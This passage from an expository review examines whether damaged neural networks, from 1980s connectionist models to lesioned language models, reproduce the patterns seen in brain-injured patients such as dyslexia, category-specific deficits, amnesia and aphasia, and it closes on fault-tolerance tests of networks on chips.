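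A conventional program that first finds the closest known spelling and then looks up its meaning would behave differently. Damage to its table of meanings could turn "cat" into "dog", but not into "cot", because the program would already have identified the word. A theorist who prefers this design has to assume that patients who make both kinds of error have damage in two places. A program in which spelling and meaning interact throughout could make both kinds of error, but its author would need an independent reason for choosing that design.

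To test whether the result depended on details of the model, Plaut and Shallice tried several layouts, used a different learning procedure, and added a second network that turned meanings into speech sounds, which removed the need for the cosine rule. The mixture of errors persisted as long as working attractors lay between the lesion and the output. NETtalk's performance fell gradually as noise increased, even though activity passed through it only once and such networks cannot form attractors. Gradual decline and the errors of deep dyslexia therefore have different causes, and the errors are evidence for attractors in particular, which many distributed networks lack.

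Some of the match between the network's errors and the patients' errors was built into the model. Hinton and Shallice wrote the 68 features by hand, and Plaut and Shallice admit that the choice was "based more on computational than empirical grounds". Any system that gives words with similar meanings similar codes will tend to make semantic errors, as Chater and Oaksford's argument implies. The visual errors after damage to the part of the network that represents meaning are more impressive, because the feature list alone does not produce them.

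Plaut and Shallice mention three patients who fit less well because they made semantic errors in reading but few or no visual ones. Researchers believed that at least two of them had damage at the stage that produces the sounds of words. But when Plaut and Shallice damaged their output network, it also produced the full mixture of errors.

### Living and non-living things

Some patients lose knowledge of one kind of object. In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described four people who had survived herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, and could no longer identify most living things. One of them, JBR, adequately defined 79 per cent of the non-living things named aloud but only 8 per cent of the living things. JBR could explain what a briefcase was for, but described a daffodil only as a "plant". Other patients show the reverse pattern. The obvious explanation is that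 the brain stores knowledge of living things separately from knowledge of non-living things.

Warrington and colleagues suggested that the brain might instead divide knowledge into what things look like and what they do. People tell animals apart mostly by appearance, so damage to visual knowledge would impair knowledge of animals most. But these patients also forgot non-visual facts about animals. One of them recognised only 58 per cent of animals from descriptions that healthy people rated as easy, such as "king of the jungle" for a lion.

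Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, began by testing the assumption that people know living things mainly by their appearance and non-living things mainly by their function. They asked 42 students to read dictionary definitions and underline either the words about appearance or the words about function. For living things, visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones by 7.7 to 1. For non-living things the ratio was 1.4 to 1, so visual descriptions were still more common.

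Farah and McClelland's network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meanings. They made 60 of the meaning units visual and 20 functional, following the overall ratio in the definitions. The network learned ten living and ten non-living things. Each living thing used about 16 visual and 2 functional units, and each non-living thing used about 9 visual and 7 functional units. They scored a response as correct if it was closer to the right name or picture than to any of the other 19, so random guessing would be correct 5 per cent of the time.

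| Visual meaning units destroyed | Non-living, correct | Living, correct | Living, match to original meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 97% | 98% | 0.84 |
| 40% | 91% | 86% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 88% | 70% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 80% | 22% | 0.40 |
| 99% | 73% | 5% | 0.32 |

Destroying functional units instead left performance on living things perfect but reduced performance on non-living things to 73 per cent at the highest level of damage. The network therefore showed both selective deficits, although it had no separate stores for living and non-living things.

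Farah and McClelland's model also explained the patients' loss of non-visual facts. With nearly all the visual units gone, the pattern over the undamaged functional units matched the correct pattern less closely for living things (0.65) than for non-living things (0.81). Units in the model support one another through their connections, and a living thing has too few functional units for them to reach their proper activity without the visual ones. Farah and McClelland called this a need for "critical mass".

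The same dependence makes the decline less graceful, because mutual support hides small losses and then magnifies large ones. In the table, the match between the damaged and original meanings of living things falls fairly evenly as damage increases, but the proportion of correct answers drops from 70 to 22 per cent between two neighbouring levels. The decline also depended on the training method. The main version of the network shrank every weight by 2 per cent after each pass through the items, which forced it to spread its associations over many connections. A version without this step performed perfectly before damage but deteriorated much more after it.

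In another experiment, Farah and McClelland cut connections from the name units to the visual meaning units. After losing 80 per cent of these connections, the network identified 66 per cent of non-living things from their names, but after losing all of them it identified 80 per cent. Partial damage was worse because the few surviving connections carried a distorted signal that interfered with the intact functional knowledge.

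As evidence about minds, this model has an advantage over the reading network. Farah and McClelland obtained the proportions of visual and functional features from healthy students, not from patients' errors. The patterns were random, so the results do not depend on the choice of particular features. They warned that their measures differed from clinical tests and that one result could not settle whether the mind works this way. They argued only that all parts of a network take part in its computations and that parts of a representation support one another.

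### Opposite deficits in one network

The patient PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. Another patient, CAV, could read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation, which is traditionally taken as evidence for separate mechanisms, or modules.

David Plaut reported in 1995 that lesions to a single reading network could reproduce two opposite impairments seen in patients, one worse for abstract words and the other worse for concrete words. As Bullinaria describes it, the network came from Plaut's work with Shallice and converted the spelling of 40 words into meanings and then into sounds. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones. Words with many features made good use of the clean-up units, while words with few depended more on the direct path from the letters.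 Removing connections on the direct path therefore harmed abstract words more, and removing connections to the clean-up units harmed concrete words more, even though no part of the network dealt with only one kind of word.

Plaut's "Double dissociation without modularity" seemed to conflict with the rule, argued for by Bullinaria and Nick Chater in the same year, that large networks without modules show only single dissociations. Bullinaria later concluded that the two results were compatible and that the disagreement was mostly about the word "module". Plaut had damaged two places that did different work, which some researchers would call modules and others would not. Either way, it would be wrong to infer from the pattern seen in PW and CAV that this network had separate stores for concrete and abstract words, as a neuropsychologist might infer about the brain.

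Network size matters because individual connections tend to contribute more to the output in small networks. Bullinaria measured this contribution by dividing the input that an output unit receives over one connection by the unit's total input. If this ratio is far below 1, losing the connection changes little, and errors appear only after many losses. If it is above 1, losing that connection alone can reverse the output. In a task with ten input and ten output units, a network with 30 intermediate units had many ratios well above 1, while a network with 100 had very few. Bullinaria recommends tens or even hundreds of times as many intermediate units as the task strictly requires. In smaller networks, accidents of training can produce a dissociation in either direction.

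After Hinton and Shallice cut connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units in their network, it still read 75 per cent of the food words but no more than 34 per cent of any other category. In a patient, this would look like evidence for a separate store of food words. The effect did not appear in a second copy of the network trained from different random starting weights. Plaut's network was also small, with only ten units in each intermediate and clean-up group, but the number of features per word can explain his result, regardless of which units were damaged.

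Training frequency explains another apparent exception to Bullinaria and Chater's rule. Virginia Marchman's 1993 model of English past tenses seemed to lose regular verbs before irregular ones, the reverse of the usual order, but its training had included some irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Bullinaria reproduced the reversal by varying frequency alone. When irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, light damage harmed mainly the regular items and heavy damage mainly the irregular ones. Two patients with the same condition at different stages could therefore appear to show a double dissociation.

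### A replication with mixed results

Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues linked different diseases to different kinds of simulated damage. Survivors of herpes encephalitis often have most trouble with living things. People with semantic dementia, a disease that slowly destroys the front of the temporal lobes, usually lose knowledge of all categories alike. The researchers' network had a central hub of units connecting names, verbal descriptions and visual features. Removing connections from the network impaired all categories equally, as in semantic dementia, while adding noise to the weights impaired knowledge of animals more than knowledge of other categories, as after encephalitis.

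Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tried to reproduce this result with two training sets. One came with published software for the model, and they generated the other from a statistical template in the original description of the hub network. Each set had 48 items with 216 features, and in both sets animals resembled one another more than artefacts did. They trained 20 networks on each set and damaged every network in four ways, ten times at each level of damage.

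| Type of damage | Set from the software | Set from the template |
|---|---|---|
| Connections removed | both equally impaired | artefacts worse |
| Noise added to weights | animals worse | animals worse, by less |
| Units removed | animals slightly worse | artefacts slightly worse |
| All weights scaled down | animals slightly worse | artefacts slightly worse |

The attempt succeeded with the software's training set and failed with the other. When Guest and colleagues generated 19 more sets from the template, removing connections again tended to harm performance on artefacts more. The effects of removing units and scaling weights were too variable to interpret. Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used neither training set, so these results do not show that the original simulation was wrong.

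The results differed because animals had about 42 features in the software's set and about 36 in the template's, while artefacts had about 25 in both. Extra features protect an item against the loss of connections, but close resemblance to other items makes it easier to confuse with them. In the software's set, these two effects happened to cancel out. Guest and colleagues recovered the original result when they gave animals in the template's set more features.

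Lambon Ralph and colleagues had also attributed the difference to lost connections "dimming" attractors, while noise distorts them. Guest and colleagues found that positive and negative weights were about equally common, so removing connections at random removes inhibition about as often as excitation. Scaling down all the weights seems a better model of dimming, but it did not have the expected effect with either training set.

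The type of damage does not always matter. Plaut and Shallice got the same mixture of errors whether they removed units, removed connections or added noise. In a model of routine sequences of actions, Guest and colleagues found that four of five types of damage had equivalent effects. The type of damage does matter when the deficit depends on statistical differences between groups of training items, such as animals and artefacts. If a model matches patients with such a deficit, the match is weak evidence until the modeller has shown that it also occurs with other reasonable training sets.

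### Recent memories and old ones

Damage to the inner parts of both temporal lobes can leave a person unable to remember new events. It also removes memories from before the injury, but mostly recent ones, and many of these return if the patient recovers. In *Amnesia and Distributed Memory*, a chapter of the second PDP volume, McClelland and Rumelhart conceded that these facts "seem to contradict the most basic assumptions" of superposition. If a network stores old and new memories in the same connections, it is hard to see how an injury could affect mainly the new ones.

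They proposed that the age of a memory matters inside each connection. Learning adds receptors to a synapse, and each receptor has three sites that must be secure before it works. At first a chemical, which they called gamma, holds each site in place like a clamp on a glued joint. Over months and years the sites set permanently and no longer need the clamp. The injury depletes gamma. If γ is its concentration, the chance that gamma is holding an unset site at a given moment is

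p = γ / (1 + γ)

and a receptor with u unset sites works with probability pᵘ. In healthy people they took p to be 0.5. If amnesia lowers it to 0.1, the formula gives these chances that a receptor works:

| Unset sites | Healthy | Amnesic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (new memory) | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0 (old memory) | 100% | 100% |

New memories therefore lose almost all their strength, while the oldest lose none. In simulated amnesia, the strongest memories were two to three years old, because newer ones depended on gamma and older ones had decayed. Psychiatric patients tested after electroconvulsive therapy had shown a similar peak for events three to five years old. When McClelland and Rumelhart restored gamma, memories at least a year old at the time of injury recovered almost fully, even after a year of amnesia, but those less than a day old were mostly gone after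 a month.

The model fitted the evidence less well over short periods. Some studies had found that amnesic patients forget new material faster than other people within hours or days, but in the model this difference appeared only after about ten days. McClelland and Rumelhart suggested adding a second, faster process of setting. Gamma was speculative, and they presented it as one of several ways connections might change.

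The repair shows that amnesia is compatible with superposition, but it is not evidence for it. In these simulations, McClelland and Rumelhart calculated how much of a single memory would survive, without running a network. They acknowledged that their account up to that point had not depended on distributed storage. A system that kept each memory in its own synapses would produce the same curves if its receptors became fixed in the same way.

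McClelland and Rumelhart found more direct support in what amnesic patients can still learn. Neal Cohen had people move a lever to a stop and later try to repeat the movement. After a delay, amnesic patients were much worse than other participants at reproducing the last movement, but just as good at reproducing the average of all the movements. McClelland and Rumelhart obtained the same pattern from a network of 16 units by making each change to the weights smaller, so that single events left only faint traces but what they had in common accumulated. Superposition produces this result without any extra mechanism, although a conventional program that kept a running average would produce it too.

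### One hemisphere or two

In the 1950s the surgeon William Scoville removed the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. The operation left HM with profound and permanent memory loss. Patients who had similar surgery on one side had only mild problems. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues note in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* (2013) that researchers have seen this contrast in many species and abilities, even when the total amount of damage is similar. If loss depended only on how much tissue was missing, as Rumelhart and McClelland had roughly claimed, similar amounts of damage should cause similar losses, whether the damage is on one side or both.

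Schapiro and colleagues modelled the effects of damage to one or both sides of the brain with a version of the hub network whose hub was split into left and right halves. Units had 90 per cent of the possible connections within a half and 10 per cent of those between halves. Ten networks learned 48 objects. The researchers then removed connections from one half, or the same total number from across both. Networks with damage on both sides did much worse at naming pictures and at matching words to pictures. Even the complete loss of one half had a fairly small effect, especially if some retraining followed.

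A simpler network, without loops, shows why. The network can match a name to a picture if both produce similar patterns in the hub. Suppose that the two patterns are identical before damage, and that a fraction R of the connections into one half survives. On average, the cosine between the patterns in that half falls to R. Activity there also becomes weaker, so that half counts for less in the overall comparison, again in proportion to R. With R_L surviving on the left and R_R on the right, the overall similarity is

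(R_L² + R_R²) / (R_L + R_R)

The next table applies this formula.

| Connections lost from one half | Similarity, damage on one side | Similarity, same loss spread over both |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When only one side is damaged, its distorted signal becomes fainter as the damage increases, so the intact side dominates. Beyond a loss of about 59 per cent, further damage to that side improves the match, much as cutting the last connections helped Farah and McClelland's network. If both sides are damaged, their signals are equally distorted and neither can correct the other. The formula gives average similarity, not the proportion of correct answers, but it agreed closely with the simulations.

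A brain that stored a copy of each memory in each hemisphere would show the same contrast. Losing every copy on one side would erase no memories, while losing a random half of the copies on each side would erase a quarter of the memories. Schapiro and colleagues found no sign of extra duplication between the halves of their networks, but accepted that they could not rule it out in brains. The contrast is therefore not evidence for distributed storage over copies, although it does show that severe loss after damage to both sides is compatible with a distributed network.

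### How gradual the decline is in patients

Semantic dementia provides the best clinical support for step 1. Schapiro and colleagues note that these patients lose knowledge over time and retain some of it even after extensive loss of tissue. Nadeau (2020), in *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function*, uses attractors to explain the order of their errors. As connections disappear, the attractor basins for unusual items become shallow and vanish before those for typical ones. A patient who can no longer name a donkey may call it a horse, or an animal, or say nothing. Nadeau argues that researchers have found this pattern in patients, but he advocates the PDP approach and says that he presents his account with "little qualification".

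A decline that is gradual over years may not be gradual relative to the amount of damage, because the disease itself advances slowly and patients keep using and relearning words as it does. In the simulations by Schapiro and colleagues, retraining between lesions made the networks more robust. To separate the effects of damage from those of time, researchers need patients who lost different amounts of tissue all at once.

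Surgery for epilepsy comes closer to this. Schapiro and colleagues describe patients from whom surgeons had removed the front of one temporal lobe. Nearly all of them scored within the normal range on standard tests of word and object knowledge, whereas most patients with semantic dementia, who had lost tissue on both sides, did not. But accuracy on these tests understated the surgical patients' impairment. They took two to three times as long to answer as healthy older people, even on the simpler tests. On more demanding measures, which included rare words and response times, patients who had lost more tissue did worse, as Lashley's rats had.

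## Clinical comparison: damaged language models and people with aphasia

Hinton and Shallice wrote the word meanings of their 40-word network by hand, so part of its resemblance to patients with deep dyslexia came from their choices. Language models are less open to this objection, because they learn to predict ordinary text and nobody designs them to imitate brain injury. In 2025 and 2026, several groups damaged such models to test whether their language breaks down the way people's does after a stroke.

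### Aphasia and the reasons for the comparison

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. Clinicians classify it by whether a person speaks fluently, understands others and can repeat what others say. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main types. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases that often lack word endings and small words such as "the", but they understand fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little, use wrong words and sounds, and understand poorly. People with conduction aphasia mainly have trouble repeating things, and those with anomic aphasia, usually the mildest type, mainly have trouble finding words.

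Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, hope that a damaged model could serve as a "digital twin" of a patient and help clinicians choose a therapy. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, want to use more than a century of research linking the sites of brain injuries to symptoms as an outside standard for judging which parts of a model matter for language.

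All the models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The weights of both parts form large tables called matrices.

Clinical tests of aphasia rely on pictures, speech and gestures, which text-only models cannot handle. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts a short clinical test to written text. In its four parts, the model writes a few sentences on topics such as a happy childhood memory, picks the right word from six, answers yes-or-no questions such as "Are witnesses questioned by police?", and repeats words and sentences exactly. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checks the longer answers for 19 symptoms, including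 invented words, missing function words and getting stuck on a phrase.

To validate this scoring, five speech-language pathologists rated 561 texts by patients and damaged models. On the 82 texts that more than one of them rated, their agreement beyond chance was 0.286, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini's agreement with the majority was 0.255. Gemini's scoring is therefore about as consistent as the experts', but neither is reliable for a single symptom. Large differences between whole categories of symptoms are more reliable evidence.

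### Five models and 112,426 outputs

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) used the TAB to systematically survey damage in five models with about a billion weights each: Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, both with and without instruction tuning, and an instruction-tuned Gemma 3. Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

The researchers damaged seven matrices in every layer, one at a time. Four belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens count, and the value and output matrices pass on the information from those tokens. The other three, the gate, up and down matrices, make up the feed-forward part. Each weight in the chosen matrix was set to zero with probability s, the severity of the damage, which was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The damaged models answered 20 prompts, and Gemini scored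 112,426 outputs.

Gemini also scored 6,000 transcripts of human speech from AphasiaBank for the same symptoms, a thousand from people with each of five types of aphasia and a thousand from people without aphasia. Every symptom appeared somewhere in the damaged models' outputs, but the mixtures were largely unlike those of patients. The models got stuck in repetition in 43 per cent of outputs, compared with 11 per cent of the human texts. Trouble finding words appeared in only 0.3 per cent of outputs but 22 per cent of human texts, and unclear meaning in 14 per cent of outputs and 45 per cent of human texts. Symptoms also combined differently. Among the texts that the pathologists had rated, 50 of the 306 human ones fitted the template for a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 from models did.

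A comparison limited to stories told by patients and open-ended answers from models suggests that damage explains little of this difference. Each figure in the next table is the average percentage of texts that showed a symptom in that category.

| Category of symptom | Patients | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
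| Speech sounds | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, stock phrases, going off topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

On average, damage changed no category by more than 1.3 points. The intact models already repeated themselves and drifted off topic, partly because Roll and colleagues had them output the most probable token at every step, which encourages loops. When the researchers allowed one model to output less probable tokens and penalised repetition, the loops disappeared in the cases they checked. The survey therefore reflects how small models write under these settings at least as much as it reflects the effects of damage.

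The averages are also small because many lesions did almost nothing. Roll and colleagues found hardly any effect from damage to layers more than about 70 per cent of the way through a model. AphasiaBank's patients are in the collection because their injuries harmed their language, so the survey compares all damage to models with only the brain damage that impaired language. Roll and colleagues also compared only texts with at least one symptom, and repetition and wandering still dominated the models' outputs. But intact models show these symptoms too, so this restriction does not pick out the harmful lesions.

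### Rising severity, model size and instruction tuning

Symptoms changed gradually as damage increased. Removing another quarter of a matrix's weights typically shifted the symptom profile by about 3.7 percentage points, measured as the straight-line distance between two sets of symptom rates. This is equivalent to a change of about 0.8 points in each of 21 symptoms. The profiles for attention and feed-forward damage were also 3.7 points apart on average, and 8.1 points apart when a matrix lost all its weights. Feed-forward damage more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms. These figures are weak evidence about any single network, because an average over many models and layers can look gradual even if each model fails abruptly at a different point.

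Roll and colleagues removed the key matrices from the first 13 layers of Gemma, about 3.8 million of its roughly one billion weights, and its answers shrank to about a tenth of their normal length. Removing the same number of weights at random left the length and variety of its answers almost unchanged. A language model can therefore tolerate random damage well but lose most of its output when the same amount of damage follows its internal structure. Strokes also follow the brain's structure, so random damage simulates them poorly.

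Larger models needed heavier damage before they showed symptoms. In a model with seven billion weights, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. When Roll and colleagues damaged the gate matrices of several layers together, removing a quarter of their weights caused repetition in 41 per cent of outputs, but the same loss from the key matrices had almost no effect. These small follow-up tests do not establish that size itself protects against losing a fixed proportion of weights, because they used models from a different family and one matrix in one layer is a smaller share of a bigger network.

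Instruction tuning reduced the number of symptoms by 81 per cent but barely changed their relative frequencies. The reduction does not necessarily mean that tuned models resist damage better. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that untuned models tend to repeat themselves even when undamaged, unless something discourages repetition. Their symptom totals can therefore include many symptoms that were present before the damage.

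### Matching individual patients

Yang and colleagues matched patients much more closely by looking for a lesion that suited each one. They used LLaVA 1.6, a model that can process pictures and has 13 billion weights in its language part, and a standard test in which people name 175 pictures. The patients were 278 people with aphasia after a stroke in the left hemisphere. Yang and colleagues sorted every response into seven categories. For a picture of a butterfly, "moth" is a semantic error, "buttercup" a sound-alike error, "dragonfly" a mixed error and "table" an unrelated one. The other categories are correct responses, invented words and no response.

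They damaged one of the model's 40 layers at a time by multiplying weights by random factors:

w′ = w(1 + ε)

Here ε comes from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. Even at 1.1, the noise reverses the sign of about 18 per cent of the affected weights. The researchers also varied the share of the layer's units that received noise, from 10 to 100 per cent. They ran each of the resulting 4,000 settings 50 times with different random choices, producing 200,000 damaged versions.

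As the damage grew, correct answers fell steadily from 96.5 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Noise in the late layers produced semantic errors first and invented words later, while noise in the early layers soon led to invented words or silence. Accuracy averaged 20 per cent with damage to the first layer and 72 per cent with damage to the last. Roll and colleagues also found early layers more important, but Fridriksson and colleagues damaged the same model in much the same way and reported that the first five layers were unusually robust. Details of the procedure can evidently affect how gradually a model declines and where it is vulnerable.

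The model matched a patient in a category if its score differed from the patient's by no more than patients' scores vary when they repeat the test. The next table shows how many patients Yang and colleagues matched in at least six of the seven categories.

| Source of the match | Patients matched |
|---|---|
| Best of 200,000 damaged versions | 97.8% |
| Same setting, typical result over 50 random choices | 55.8% |
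| Best of 5 damaged versions drawn at random | 34.9% |
| Best of 5 artificial profiles with similar statistics | 25.8% |
| One damaged version drawn at random | 13.4% |

The result in the first row is due in large part to the size of the search. With the same number of attempts, real damaged versions had a modest advantage over artificial profiles, matching 34.9 per cent against 25.8 per cent. When five matching categories were enough, the advantage disappeared, at 62.7 against 63.4 per cent. Yang and colleagues did not give the artificial profiles 200,000 attempts, so nobody knows how many patients those would have matched. Choosing the best version for each patient is a form of fitting, although they describe their method as free of fitting to individual patients. They did not test the chosen versions on new pictures or another task.

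Patients who mainly made sound-alike errors averaged 67 in 175 responses, or 38 per cent, while the model's rate peaked at 8.4 per cent, even in its most susceptible layer. Four of the six patients whom Yang and colleagues could not match had this profile. They explain that the model does not organise its vocabulary by sound, so damage to word selection produces an invented string more easily than a real word that sounds similar. A model that learns from text and pictures apparently reproduces errors that depend on meaning better than those that depend on speech.

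Yang and colleagues add that similar outputs do not imply similar mechanisms. Fridriksson and colleagues tried to compare a damaged model with patients' brains more directly. They used patients' scans to train formulas that estimate the damage to 24 brain regions from a person's pattern of errors. Then they entered the damaged model's errors and compared the estimated brain damage with the real damage of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The estimate matched these patients' damage better than that of five random patients in 67 per cent of naming conditions and 68 per cent of sentence-completion conditions, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

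This test reveals little about the model's internal workings, because the formulas use only its error rates. Any device that produced the same proportions of errors would get the same score. Data from the patients whose scans served as the standard were also used to train the formulas. For picture naming, the average gain in correlation over random patients was only 0.013. The result mainly confirms that errors predict lesion sites in people, and that a damaged language model can produce error profiles within the human range.

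### Producing a chosen type of aphasia

Other researchers tried to produce particular syndromes. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reports that targeted damage to a mixture-of-experts model reproduced both Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. Each layer of such a model contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared a mixture-of-experts model with a conventional one. They trained copies of each on speech from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and noted which components contributed most to the learning. They then overwrote up to 2 per cent of the original models' components with random weights, starting with those linked most closely to one syndrome. They used a text version of a clinical test to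 give each damaged model an Aphasia Quotient, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is below 93.8 in patients with aphasia.

Scores fell steadily as the damage grew, and targeted damage lowered them more than random damage of the same size. In the mixture-of-experts model, damage meant to reproduce Wernicke's aphasia lowered scores faster than damage meant to reproduce Broca's. In the conventional model, scores under the two kinds of damage soon converged, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overlapping storage. The convergence fits a distributed network, but it also means that damage to the conventional model did not separate the two syndromes by severity.

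The evidence that the damaged models reproduce particular types of aphasia is thin. The Aphasia Quotient measures severity, so a fall in it does not indicate which type a model resembles. The intact models scored only 94 to 95, so a small loss of any kind would take them below the clinical cut-off. Wang and colleagues used a classifier to tell the two types apart, and it assigned 80 to 95 per cent of outputs to the intended type. But those outputs came from the copies trained to imitate patients, not from the damaged models. For the damaged models, they illustrate the types with replies to a single question, "How are you today?" A model with damage aimed at Broca's aphasia answered "Yes", a short reply that is not enough for a diagnosis.

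That classifier also had to label every text, even nonsense, as either Broca-like or Wernicke-like. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* addresses this problem with a classifier that has a separate category, "model scrambles", for machine-like failures such as endless loops, stray brackets and formulaic repetition. The other categories are healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and conduction and anomic aphasia combined. The researchers trained the classifier on 2,584 AphasiaBank transcripts and 259 scrambles, and it correctly classified 83 per cent of transcripts not used in training.

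They damaged attention heads, the units within an attention layer that work in parallel. To make a model retell Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich in the manner of a chosen type of aphasia, the search took three steps:

1. It removed each head alone and ranked the heads by how strongly the classifier then favoured the chosen type.
2. It removed heads together, in that order, until the classifier gave the chosen type a probability above 0.5.
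3. It restored every head that the result did not need.

The main test had 42 settings, combining seven models, two tasks and three targets (any aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's). The search reached the target in 38 settings and produced scrambled text in the other four. Methods that used statistics of patients' speech instead of the classifier succeeded in at most 10. Another search that also used the classifier, but optimized its score more aggressively, succeeded in 23, and most of its failures were scrambled text. Aphasia-like text is therefore not trivial to produce, and damaged models often produce nonsense of a kind that patients do not speak.

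Because the search looks for whatever raises the classifier's score, it could have found text that only the classifier would label aphasic. Human experts agreed with 90 per cent of the classifier's labels for the damaged models' answers. If that rate holds among the 38 successes, experts would accept about 34 of them. The classifier did less well on text from intact models whose activations the researchers had altered to push them towards aphasic speech. It matched either of two experts on 65 per cent of these answers and missed many of the scrambles. The 90 per cent figure therefore applies to this search and these tasks, and may not hold for other kinds of damage.

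The successes were also fragile, since restoring a single head often undid the effect. Of the resulting answers, 80 per cent were scrambled and 13 per cent read like healthy speech. The lesions impaired language generally, and a typical damaged model answered 4 of 15 short questions correctly, compared with 8.5 before. But while a patient's Broca's aphasia normally affects other speech as well as the retelling of Cinderella, damage that produced Broca-like or Wernicke-like text on one task produced the same type on other prompts in only 1 of 184 answers.

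The lesions for the two syndromes shared about half their attention heads, three times as many as expected by chance. This suggests that the heads serve many aspects of language at once, as a connectionist would expect. The overlap is weaker evidence that the models resemble the brain, because strokes in different places tend to cause different types of aphasia.

### Searched-for and surveyed damage

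The studies seem to contradict one another mainly because some are searches, which show that a certain kind of damage exists, and others are surveys, which show what damage usually does. Suppose that one lesion in a thousand produces text like a given patient's. A survey would find such text in 0.1 per cent of cases, and the conclusion would be that models break down differently from people. A search of 4,000 independent lesions would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one that produces such text, which could be reported as a match.

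The measures differ as well. Roll and colleagues scored continuous text for many symptoms, whereas Yang and colleagues counted types of single-word answers, which are too short to go off topic or repeat at length. The kind of damage may also contribute. In a preliminary comparison with 81 patients, Yang and colleagues matched 81 per cent by adding noise but only about 55 per cent by setting weights to zero, the method Roll and colleagues used.

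Finding a lesion that reproduces a patient's symptoms is weak evidence that a model resembles the brain. Large networks can be lesioned in so many ways that some lesions would probably produce those symptoms even if the network worked quite differently from a brain. A survey of lesions tests the resemblance more directly, because if two systems organised language in the same way, similar injuries should usually cause similar symptoms. Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia depends on details of how the brain learns and processes language, and does not follow from disrupting just any language system. Their data support this for small text-only models, although the case is weaker because the intact models already showed symptoms and the analysis included harmless lesions. For the connectionist argument, their conclusion would mean that two systems can both store language in distributed form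 and decline gradually, yet fail in different ways.

A decisive comparison would have to test a damaged model on results it had not been fitted to. Researchers could damage a model so that its picture naming matches a patient's and then, without further adjustment, use it to predict how well that patient repeats sentences or understands questions. People and models would have to do the same tasks and meet the same rule for inclusion, such as a given drop from their level before the damage. Clinicians would score the answers without knowing which came from a machine, and would be able to label an answer as nonsense. The models would also need to work with speech, since models that use only text are unlikely to confuse words because they sound alike.

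A fair test would give rival systems the same 200,000 attempts to match patients. If a symbolic program with a noisy dictionary matched as many, the match would not favour networks. Recovery might distinguish networks from rival systems better than damage does. Yang and colleagues note that in *Bridging Brains and Models*, retraining the surviving parts of a damaged model restored some of its language. Hinton and Sejnowski measured how far words left out of the retraining also recovered in their small network. Making the same measurement in both models and patients would be the most useful.

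## Stress tests: the faults that break a network suddenly

In the aphasia studies, random damage to a language model often did little, while the same amount aimed at particular parts could wreck its output. Engineers encountered the same contrast around 1990, when they began planning to build neural networks on chips. A chip may leave the factory with broken connections, so they needed to know what a particular fault would do to a particular trained network. Several tested the popular belief that networks naturally tolerate faults.

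### One weight out of two hundred

Segee (1992), in *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, called this belief "simply not true". Segee trained networks with one input, 100 hidden units and one output to reproduce a sine wave between −6 and 6. Each network went through 30 evenly spaced examples 100,000 times. Segee then set each of the 200 weights to zero in turn and measured the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. Losing the most important single weight raised the error by between 1.4 and 2.8, depending on the training method. The damaged network therefore did worse than one that always answered zero, which would have an error of about 0.7.

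Segee also studied the combined effect of several faults. A network with only 50 weights has almost 100 million possible sets of seven, too many to try, so Segee removed the most damaging weight, searched the damaged network for the next most damaging one, and so on. Finding seven weights this way takes 329 tests but can miss a more harmful combination. After a few such removals, the sine networks' error grew to about twenty times the size of the sine wave.

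These networks faced a harder test than NETtalk or the word network of the 1980s because they output numbers, so even small errors counted. A network that chooses among sounds or words can tolerate a small error because only its strongest answer matters. Segee also found that changing a weight by 10 per cent did only about a tenth as much harm as deleting it. This supports the suspicion that the noise tests on NETtalk were a poor guide to the effect of losing connections.

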